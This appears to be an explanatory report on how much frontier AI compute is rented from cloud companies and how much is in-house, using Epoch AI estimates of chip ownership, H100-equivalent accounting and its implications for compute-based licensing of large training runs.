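# How much frontier AI compute sits outside rented cloud capacity

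## What it means to rent, own or operate AI compute

AI compute is the computing capacity companies use to build and run artificial intelligence models. It consists of specialised chips, housed in data centers by the tens of thousands, and the power supply and networks they need. The companies that train the most capable models are the frontier developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta, which owns Facebook; and SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute from cloud companies, which control data centers and sell the use of them over the internet. Google DeepMind uses machines owned by its parent company.

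This difference matters for AI policy because several proposals would require a government licence for any very large training run and would have the compute supplier check that the developer holds one. That is straightforward when the developer rents from a cloud company, but a developer that supplies its own compute would have to check itself.

Rules of this kind make up an operator-based regime. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how one could work, modelled on the rules that require banks to know their customers. The cloud company checks who the customer is. Its billing records already show how many chips the customer uses and for how many hours, so it can tell whether a run above the legal threshold is possible. If so, the company asks for the licence, and if the customer has none, it withholds the machines or reports the customer to the authorities.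 It can do all this without looking at the customer's code or data.

The scheme relies on a second party that can refuse the customer. Cloud companies are hardly neutral, since a refusal costs them a sale, and some have closer ties to their customers. Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, suppliers and competitors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Still, a cloud company is a separate firm with its own legal liability, and it can cut off the customer's access. A law can also cover in-house operators, as Heim and colleagues want, but Google would still have no separate provider that could refuse it when it uses its own compute.

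### Training and inference

During training, a program passes a very large body of text or other data through a model in batches, adjusting the model's internal numbers after each batch to improve its predictions. At the frontier, this takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months and exchanging results throughout. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses.

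Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Although one answer needs few chips, a popular product needs many because it answers huge numbers of people at the same time.

Training a model and running a chatbot should look different to the operator of the machines. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep a linked block of chips at a fairly constant load and to exchange little data with the outside world, whereas a chatbot exchanges data with users constantly. But both can use the same chips, and developers move chips between tasks. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Research experiments and the later refinement of a trained model draw on the same pool. A training licence therefore has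 to apply to a particular run, because there is no separate stock of training machines that a regulator could register or seal.

### The layers of a data center

An AI data center has four layers, and a different company can own or run each one. The bottom layer is the building and its power supply, which typically has to deliver about twice as much electricity as the chips alone use, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The second is the chips, which sit in servers that a fast network links into clusters so that many chips can work on one task. The third is daily operation, which includes guarding the site, replacing failed parts, running the network and assigning machines to tasks. The top layer is the workload, the program that runs on the chips.

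The owner holds the chips, the operator runs the data center from day to day, and the user runs workloads on it. The table splits daily operation into two rows because one company may run the building while another controls the machines inside it.

| | OpenAI on Microsoft's cloud | Google DeepMind on Google's machines | A developer with leased chips in a leased building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Microsoft | Google | Landlord |
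| Chips (owner) | Microsoft | Google | Leasing company |
| Running the building | Microsoft | Google | Landlord |
| Controlling the machines | Microsoft | Google | The developer |
| Workload (user) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | The developer |

In the cloud case, OpenAI buys a service. Microsoft decides which machines will provide it, meters the hours and can end OpenAI's access. The extent of Microsoft's control depends on the kind of server. On a managed server, the provider runs its own software beneath the customer's. On a "bare metal" server, the customer is responsible for all the software, but Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls its network. It could therefore disconnect the customer.

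The table simplifies this case a little. Microsoft gets some of its capacity from neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) and rents it on to its own customers, so there can be two firms between the chips and the developer. A law would have to specify which of them does the checking.

Google DeepMind uses Google's own compute, so no outside supplier can turn it away. Google decides how much of its fleet goes to DeepMind, to other internal uses such as search, and to cloud customers such as Anthropic. One rack in a Google building can therefore be rented cloud capacity for Anthropic while an identical rack in the same building is in-house compute for DeepMind. "Rented" and "in-house" describe a relationship between companies, so a rack's hardware and location don't show which term applies.

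A developer that leases both its chips and its building buys no cloud service. A leasing company owns the chips, and a landlord supplies the site and electricity and runs the cooling. The developer controls the machines much as it would if it owned them. Anthropic has begun to make roughly this kind of arrangement. Outside partners provide the real estate, power and data-center operations, according to a Fortune report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A newly created company is to buy some of the chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

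This case is awkward for an operator-based regime because different companies run the building and the computers. In the simple version of the lease, the landlord's staff run the building but do not assign machines to tasks, and they have no record of which chips took part in which run. They can measure electricity use, however. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software classified computing jobs with high accuracy from their power draw alone, though they warn that the test conditions were tidier than those in a commercial data center. The landlord could also cut the power to stop a program, but that could stop other programs too. The leasing company is even less involved and may have no employees who have ever seen the machines. Whether anyone besides the developer can see or stop a training run therefore depends on whether the contract includes the network and servers in a partner's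 "operations".

### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

Developers use chips of very different power, so a plain count of chips says little. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e, after the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI (2026) defines the unit by peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind of calculation that suits AI work:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100}}$$

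The H100 reaches 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 (also called Ironwood) reaches 4,614 trillion, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 reaches 1,299 trillion, so a million Trainium2s count as about 0.66 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), 1 million H100e is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

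Peak operations are a convenient but crude measure because the formula leaves out how much memory a chip has, how fast it can fetch data from that memory, and how fast it can exchange results with other chips. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists Google's v6e chip as having twice the peak 16-bit speed of its v5p, but only about a third of the memory (32 gibibytes against 95) and a slower connection to it. A model that takes up 950 gibibytes would fit on ten v5p chips but would need thirty v6e chips, which together have six times the peak speed of the ten v5p chips. Google also links up to 8,960 v5p chips in one pod, its term for a tightly connected group, but only 256 v6e chips. For a large training run, where the chips must stay in step with one another, the number of chips in a pod can matter more than the speed of any single chip.

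Peak speed is also a speed that chips do not sustain. They wait for data, they break down, and some of them sit idle. The share of the peak that a workload really achieves is its utilisation, and it belongs in any step from the size of a fleet to the size of a training run:

$$\text{FLOP of a run} = \text{H100e} \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

Heim and colleagues assume a utilisation of 34 per cent in one example. At that rate, 100,000 H100e would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or roughly half as many if the run used 16-bit arithmetic throughout. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations.

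H100e figures are good enough to compare fleets whose sizes differ several times over. But if two fleets use different chips and their H100e figures are within ten or twenty per cent of each other, the figures cannot be used to tell which fleet would train a model faster.

### Ownership, use and control

Three questions about AI compute can have very different answers: who owns the world's AI chips, who uses them for frontier AI, and who controls the machines that train the leading models. People who argue about compute and licensing often conflate these questions, and the public estimates cover only the first two.

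Ownership is the easiest of the three to trace, because chipmakers report their sales. Epoch AI's count of owners credits rented compute to the cloud company, not to the developer that rents it. It may also credit a technology company with all the chips in a data center that the company shares with outside investors through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to hold particular assets and their debt). That is sensible for a study of who controls compute, and Epoch AI warns against reading the figures as a balance sheet. But the count includes AI chips used for any purpose, such as those that choose advertisements for Facebook and those that a cloud company rents to a hospital or a bank.

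Use is harder to establish because developers seldom disclose it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute available to each frontier developer, whether rented or provided by a parent company. "Use" here means availability, so temporarily idle chips still count. The estimates combine compute for research, training and inference.

Some compute is also hard to assign to one company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud and sells access to its customers, and OpenAI may be unable to move those chips to research. Epoch AI thinks its figure for OpenAI probably leaves this capacity out. It does not try to remove the equivalent capacity from its figure for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for that compute. Both choices are defensible, and a licensing rule for training could ignore this capacity because it is all used for inference.

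An operator-based regime depends on who controls the compute, which neither count measures. The figures for use include both OpenAI's rented chips and DeepMind's in-house chips, although only OpenAI has an outside supplier that could refuse it. The figures for ownership list Google's chips under Google whether DeepMind or Anthropic is training on them. A regulator would need to know which company other than the developer could have seen and stopped each training run above the threshold.

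A developer's overall mix of rented and in-house compute is a poor guide to where it does its large training runs. Suppose a developer has 1 million H100e and rents 90% of it from cloud companies. An operator-based rule would seem to fit this developer well, since by the usual measures it rents nearly everything. But its other 100,000 H100e is enough, on the arithmetic above, for a run of several times 10²⁶ FLOP every three months. The developer could serve its customers from the cloud and do all of its large training runs in-house, where no cloud company would see them.

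## Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five American companies are usually called hyperscalers because they run the largest data centers. Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell or to whom, so Epoch AI infers both, mostly from financial figures.

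### From revenue to chips

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips by computing power. Epoch AI takes its revenue from AI computing hardware in each quarter, splits it among chip models with the help of remarks on earnings calls, and divides by an estimated price:

$$\text{chips of one model} = \frac{\text{revenue} \times \text{the model's share of revenue}}{\text{average price}}$$

Price is the main uncertainty in estimating chip numbers from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales puts the 2024 price of the H100 and its close relative, the H200, at $25,000 to $32,000, so a billion dollars of revenue could mean anywhere from 31,000 to 40,000 chips. Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the totals. He said that, excluding China, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, by October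 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is a little high for the older chips and about 15% low for the newer ones. That is reasonably close for an estimate based on company accounts.

Estimating Google's chip count requires a different method because Google sold no TPUs, its own AI chips, to outsiders before 2026. It buys them from the chip designer Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion in AI semiconductor revenue in 2025. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to Google's TPUs. Epoch estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging. This gives about $12,000 for a TPUv7, though one research firm puts the price at $8,000.

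Epoch AI bases its Trainium2 estimate on Amazon's February 2026 statement that 1.4 million chips had "landed". Its earlier estimate, based on satellite data and Amazon's remarks about its data centers, was 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales records the cut, which lowered the estimate of Amazon's holdings by about 700,000 H100e. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36%, mainly because experts persuaded it that Google switches to new TPU models faster than it had assumed.

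### From chips to owners

Epoch AI counts Google as the owner of every TPU sold through 2025 and Amazon as the owner of every Trainium. Ownership of Nvidia's chips is harder to trace because Nvidia has many customers and often sells to them through server manufacturers.

Nvidia has said repeatedly that its few largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates. For example, Bloomberg analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, which is about 21% of its data-center revenue. But most of these estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. For the later quarters, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership estimates shares that fit both Nvidia's statements and the hyperscalers' capital spending. If Meta's share had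 stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the share to about 13%. It left Microsoft at 21%, with Amazon and Google at about 9% each and Oracle at 7 to 8%.

These are shares of revenue, and large buyers get more chips for their money. If hyperscalers make up a fraction $h$ of the market and get a discount $d$, the number of chips they receive per dollar, relative to the market average, is

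$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With $h$ at one half and a discount of 5 to 10%, the multiplier is between 1.03 and 1.06, so Epoch AI adds 3 to 6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts.

The evidence is better for two other owners. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, disclosed 850 megawatts of working capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that power into chips, added those CoreWeave had probably bought but could not yet plug in, and estimated a total of about 852,000 H100e. As a check, Epoch multiplied its estimate of the working chips by typical rental prices, which gave revenue of $4.9 billion for 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. For xAI, Epoch added the estimated capacities of the company's two large data centers around Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and got about 550,000 H100e.

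### How firm the estimates are

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to account for uncertainty in its estimates. It gives each uncertain input, such as a price or a customer's share, a range of plausible values. The simulation draws a random value for each input, calculates the resulting fleets, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the published estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90% interval. For Google's TPUs, the interval is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its sales intervals span about a factor of two.

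An uncertainty interval covers only the sources of error that the modellers thought to include. One of Epoch AI's models for Trainium2, based on evidence from data centers, gave a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million chips. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million was near the bottom of that range.

Estimates of each owner's share of the world total are probably more reliable than estimates of any one fleet's size. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the errors are correlated. If Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, most of its customers also own more than estimated, so their shares hardly change. The 71% depends much more on the split between hyperscalers and everyone else, and Nvidia's own statements limit how wrong that split can be.

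### The owners at the end of 2025

The table divides a world total of roughly 20 million H100e. The percentages are rounded, and the last row is the remainder.

| Owner | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
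| Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI | about 550,000 | 3% |
| Tesla | about 120,000 | 1% |
| Everyone else | about 3.2 million | 16% |

Google owns the most AI computing power because of its own chips, TPUs. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), TPUs account for almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). They also raise the five companies' combined share, because hyperscalers own only about 60% of the computing power from Nvidia chips but owned all of Google's and Amazon's custom chips through 2025.

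The last row is the least clear. Neoclouds other than CoreWeave, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, may hold most of it, and Epoch AI knows of at least dozens of them. The rest belongs to businesses that buy chips for their own models and to research bodies such as the American national laboratories. The row also includes chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates these at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e and thinks most went through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies.

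"Sovereign AI" spans these groups. Nvidia uses the term for projects that governments outside the United States promote to build national AI capacity, and sales to them made up 15% of the company's data-center revenue in 2025. Companies own most of these projects, and many of those companies are neoclouds, so the 15% figure doesn't measure government ownership. The Chinese row doesn't either, since it covers every official buyer based in mainland China.

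Companies also dominate when researchers count AI supercomputers instead of chip sales. An Epoch AI study found that private companies controlled 80% of the supercomputers' computing power, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. The difference between this figure and the 71% does not show a trend, because the 80% covers all companies and the 71% covers only five.

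### Why earlier editions give a lower share

Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI put the five companies' share at "over 60%" in one edition and "about two-thirds" in another. The difference probably comes from double counting. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip ownership explains that Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other" until 15 April, which added about 1 million H100e to the world total.

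The corrected total could explain the new percentage even if the hyperscalers did not buy a large batch of chips between editions. If the five companies held 14.2 million H100e, they would have 68% of the inflated total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected 20 million. "About two-thirds" and "over 60%" both fit 68%, though the second is vaguer. Epoch AI does not itself connect the correction with the new percentage.

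The latest ownership share is for the fourth quarter of 2025, because Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026, for which the data were not final. The market has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone at 2 million H100 equivalents, about half of Google's total TPU computing power at the end of 2025.

The new TPUs can't all be counted as Google's either. Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of 1 gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts into roughly 600,000 TPUv7s, or about 1.4 million H100e. Broadcom closed a first $35 billion round of financing for that deployment in June, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Crediting every TPU to Google would overstate the hyperscalers' share for 2026, whether the legal owner turns out to be Anthropic or a company set up to lease it the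 chips.

### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI credits a shared site to one company, and some of these sites are very large. It counts all of Colossus 2 as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, serves OpenAI, and the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. Epoch AI counts the computing hardware there as Oracle's because Oracle reportedly buys it.

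Sales figures also overstate the number of chips in operation, because Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer, and installation can take weeks or months more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. Epoch AI mostly counts xAI's chips once they are running and the hyperscalers' chips once Nvidia has booked the sale, so the table slightly understates xAI's compute relative to the hyperscalers'.

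Epoch AI's count leaves out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, because the volumes are far below Google's and Amazon's. But Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, so its real holdings are larger than the 2.3 million H100e counted. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, though sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small share of the total.

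The missing years matter more for the trend. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other chip designers. The total for early 2024 therefore omits most of the TPUs that Google had bought before 2023 and nearly all of Amazon's older chips. Adding them would raise the hyperscalers' starting share above 63% and make the rise to 71% smaller. It is hard to say how much smaller, because the early total also omits older chips that other companies owned. The rise may not continue, since Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

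### Why 71% is neither the rented share nor the in-house share

The 71% share of the world's compute includes both what developers rent from big cloud companies and what big technology companies keep for themselves. The hyperscalers as a group, like Google, divide their chips among cloud customers, their own AI laboratories and products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI calls the relative size of these uses "quite unclear".

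Meta had no cloud division when Epoch AI made these estimates, so its 11% of the world's compute was not cloud capacity for outsiders. The other four hyperscalers owned about 60%. If they rented out half of that and CoreWeave rented out everything it had, the five companies would supply 34% of the world's compute to customers. If the four rented out nine-tenths, the figure would be 58%. The hyperscalers would own 71% in both cases. The smaller neoclouds would add to the rented total without changing that share.

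The in-house share is no easier to work out. The 71% includes the Google chips that Anthropic rents, which aren't in-house for either company, and excludes xAI's data centers, which were almost by definition in-house at the end of 2025. Hyperscalers also rent compute themselves. Meta, for example, has signed contracts to rent from Google and CoreWeave.

Compute can also change from in-house to rented without changing owners. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. A count of chips by owner would be the same before and after the deal, even though Anthropic would now be renting the chips.

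## How much compute frontier developers use, and how much of it is in-house

At the end of 2025, five leading American frontier developers had about 6.1 million H100e, roughly half of it in-house. Both figures come from adding up estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which counts compute under the company that uses it and excludes chips used for other work, such as choosing advertisements at Google.

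Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025. Meta Superintelligence Labs is the division of Meta that builds its frontier models.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
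| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centers |

Epoch AI does not publish a split between in-house and rented compute, but its medians yield one by simple arithmetic. If all the compute of DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI counts as in-house, the in-house share is

$$\frac{1{,}583{,}000 + 996{,}000 + 615{,}000}{6{,}127{,}000} = \frac{3{,}194{,}000}{6{,}127{,}000} \approx 52\%$$

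OpenAI and Anthropic rented the other 48%.

These figures combine research, training and inference, so the in-house share of training alone could differ from 52%. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and everything else. The figures also cover only five companies, all American. Epoch AI says it started with these five because it knows the American industry best, but it also considers the leading Chinese laboratories frontier developers.

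### OpenAI and Anthropic: from gigawatts to chips

The evidence is best for OpenAI because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its compute. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer puts it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 (Friar, 2026). The post presents the figures as evidence that revenue grows with compute.

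Converting gigawatts into H100e requires knowing which chips use the power. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s equals about 1,210 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia had sold a few months earlier, which gives 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

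OpenAI did not say whether its 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that it covers only the computing equipment. If it covers the whole building, OpenAI would have just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025. Using that year's rental prices, Epoch AI estimates that this corresponds to 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, and some of the close agreement for 2025 may be luck.

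The estimate of Anthropic's compute relies on a figure from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in an April 2026 memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, compared with its own 1.9, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI was trying to show that Anthropic was short of compute, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure. Epoch AI allows for this with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's prospectus gives no capacity in gigawatts and no breakdown by type of chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

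Anthropic also uses a wider variety of chips than OpenAI. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2, at 754 H100e per megawatt, drew about half of Anthropic's power, and that Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs, at about 977, drew the rest. The estimate isn't very sensitive to the mix. It falls from 1.3 million H100e to 1.11 million when the Trainium2 share rises from 20% to 80%.

The spending figures don't fit the memo well. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI paid, but according to the memo it had 74% of OpenAI's power. *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, which is still only 45% of OpenAI's reported bill. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and that Trainium and TPU chips may cost less to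 rent.

Evidence from data centers favours the higher estimate. Amazon had installed about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 for Anthropic at its Project Rainier campus in Indiana by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was probably also the only user of another 200,000 H100e or so in Mississippi. A fleet in proportion to Anthropic's spending would have been about 730,000 H100e, and those two sites would have accounted for nearly all of it, leaving very little for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic was also renting. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's model implies about 820,000 four months earlier, which is plausible because Project Rainier was still growing.

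### SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: from sites and fleets to laboratories

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its compute was at two well-documented sites. Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2 held 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and compute rented from cloud companies. In its documentation, Epoch AI gives a median of 635,000 H100e, slightly higher than the table's, and includes a one-in-three chance that more of Colossus 2 was already running. Using the higher median would hardly change the in-house share.

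For Google DeepMind, the size of the parent company's fleet is only the start. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which Epoch AI estimates that 3.42 million were installed and running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025, without specifying whether she meant half of the power, the money or the computing speed. Some of the cloud half still counts as DeepMind's, because Google Cloud runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

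$$3.42 \text{ million} \times (0.50 \times 0.35 + 0.50 \times 0.57) \approx 1.6 \text{ million H100e}$$

Neither percentage comes from Google. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on an expense category that consists mostly of AI research and development, not far below the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. This is evidence that DeepMind's share is large. DeepMind's compute should also cost less, since it runs mainly on TPUs and DeepMind pays no cloud company a profit margin. The evidence for a smaller share is that Meta uses a great deal of compute to select ads and posts, and Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's.

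The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the statement about Google Cloud, because if half the compute served the cloud business and 40% trained DeepMind's models, only 10% would remain for search, advertising and consumer use of Gemini.

Epoch AI starts from 2.31 million H100e that Meta owns, of which 1.72 million are running. It assigns about 52% of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33 to 80% that it describes as "vibe-sy", and most of the rest to the recommendation systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but it then began hiring frontier researchers at great expense. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 put the recommendation systems' share of Meta's chips at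 50 to 60%. SemiAnalysis attributes to the lab about half of the compute that Meta added in 2025.

DeepMind and Meta, the two developers with the least certain figures, account for four-fifths of the in-house total. Their parent companies' total compute is fairly well known, but estimates of how the companies divide it rest mostly on judgement.

### Testing the 52%

One way to test the result is to push every estimate to the end of its interval that would change the answer most. With the three in-house developers at their low ends and the two renters at their high ends, the in-house share falls to 36%. With the ends reversed, it rises to 70%:

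$$\frac{2{,}165{,}000}{2{,}165{,}000 + 3{,}902{,}000} \approx 36\% \qquad\qquad \frac{4{,}887{,}000}{4{,}887{,}000 + 2{,}093{,}000} \approx 70\%$$

The range of 36% to 70% is a stress test, not a 90% confidence interval. Reaching either end requires all five estimates to be wrong in particular directions. Each has a 5% chance of being this far out in the required direction, so if the errors were independent, the chance of all five together would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. A rough calculation that also assumes independence, and gives each estimate a log-normal distribution, puts the 90% interval for the in-house share at about 44% to 61%.

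However, the errors in the estimates for DeepMind and Meta are not fully independent, because both estimates depend on Nvidia's sales and on how quickly buyers install new chips. The two estimates are likely to be too high or too low together, so the real interval is somewhat wider than 44% to 61%.

A more informative test changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their medians. The percentages below are calculated this way from Epoch AI's figures.

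| Change | In-house share |
|---|---|
| No change | 52% |
| Compute that Meta rents, and SpaceXAI's compute outside Colossus, count as rented | 50% |
| DeepMind has 32% of Google's running chips | 48% |
| DeepMind has 67% of Google's running chips | 57% |
| Meta's laboratory has 33% of Meta's running chips | 49% |
| Meta's laboratory has 81% of Meta's running chips | 56% |
| Google and Meta take two quarters to install new chips | 48% |
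| OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building power | 59% |
| Anthropic's fleet is in proportion to its spending | 56% |
| Microsoft's compute for OpenAI's models counts, at 25% of OpenAI's own | 49% |
| Microsoft's compute for OpenAI's models counts, at 50% of OpenAI's own | 46% |

The first change corrects the 52%, which treats each developer as wholly in-house or wholly rented, although Meta had begun to rent. Meta signed contracts with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius in 2025. Together they are worth $7 billion to $8 billion a year if the Oracle contract runs for six years. Little of that capacity was ready by December. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 suggest that Meta was then paying it at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's eventual rate. Epoch AI's median estimate of Meta's rented compute at the end of 2025 is only 91,000 H100e, with a one-in-four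 chance that Meta had none.

Counting those chips and SpaceXAI's 61,000 as rented lowers the in-house share to 49.6%. This probably counts slightly too many chips as rented, because SpaceXAI may own some of its smaller sites. But it shows that we can't tell from these estimates whether most of the compute was in-house or rented.

The last two rows add the compute Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which the figure for OpenAI probably omits. Epoch AI's documentation puts this at up to roughly 25% of OpenAI's own compute, while its earlier newsletter gave 25% as a likely figure and 50% as an upper bound. The other developers' totals do include such compute. DeepMind's covers Gemini on Google Cloud, and Anthropic's includes the compute that ran its models on other companies' platforms, which was roughly 10% of its total in 2025. Including this compute for OpenAI too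 would lower the in-house share by three percentage points or more.

There is still an argument for leaving out Microsoft's compute. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from these products, but it has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, which makes it harder to count this compute as OpenAI's.

Unlike the other rows, the true percentages for Google and Meta can change at any time, because both companies can move chips between internal uses. Google needs no outside company's permission to move chips from search to DeepMind. If Google and Meta gave their laboratories all the running AI compute they now use for other internal purposes, and Google's cloud customers kept theirs, DeepMind would have about 2.3 million H100e, Meta's laboratory would have about 1.8 million, and the in-house share would rise to 62%. Neither company could do this without severely damaging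 its advertising business, but a smaller shift for a few months is plausible.

The choice of unit also affects the comparison. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, and compares its growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit computing power. H100e evidently understates how well newer chips do this work. Two developers with equal H100e could therefore serve quite different numbers of users if one had newer chips.

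### How much of the world's compute this is

The five developers' 6.13 million H100e is 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The 3.19 million in-house H100e is about 20% of the world total, and the 2.93 million that OpenAI and Anthropic rented is about 18%.

If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the world total falls to about 12 million H100e, and the five developers have about 5.6 million of that, or 47%. Their total falls too because Google and Meta would have had fewer chips running, which lowers the estimates for their laboratories. Applying the longer delay only to the world total would overstate the five developers' share at 51%. Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably had less than half of the world's AI compute holds with either delay.

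Epoch AI doesn't fully break down the remainder. The likely users include smaller language model developers and companies that run openly available models or recommendation systems. Others use AI chips for images, sound, biology and robotics.

Some of the compute outside the 52% may also be in-house frontier compute, because Microsoft and Amazon develop large models of their own, and any compute they supply to their own laboratories would count as in-house. Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of these efforts. It considers them less mature than Google's or Meta's, but they could have a lot of compute given the size of the two companies.

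### How the split is changing

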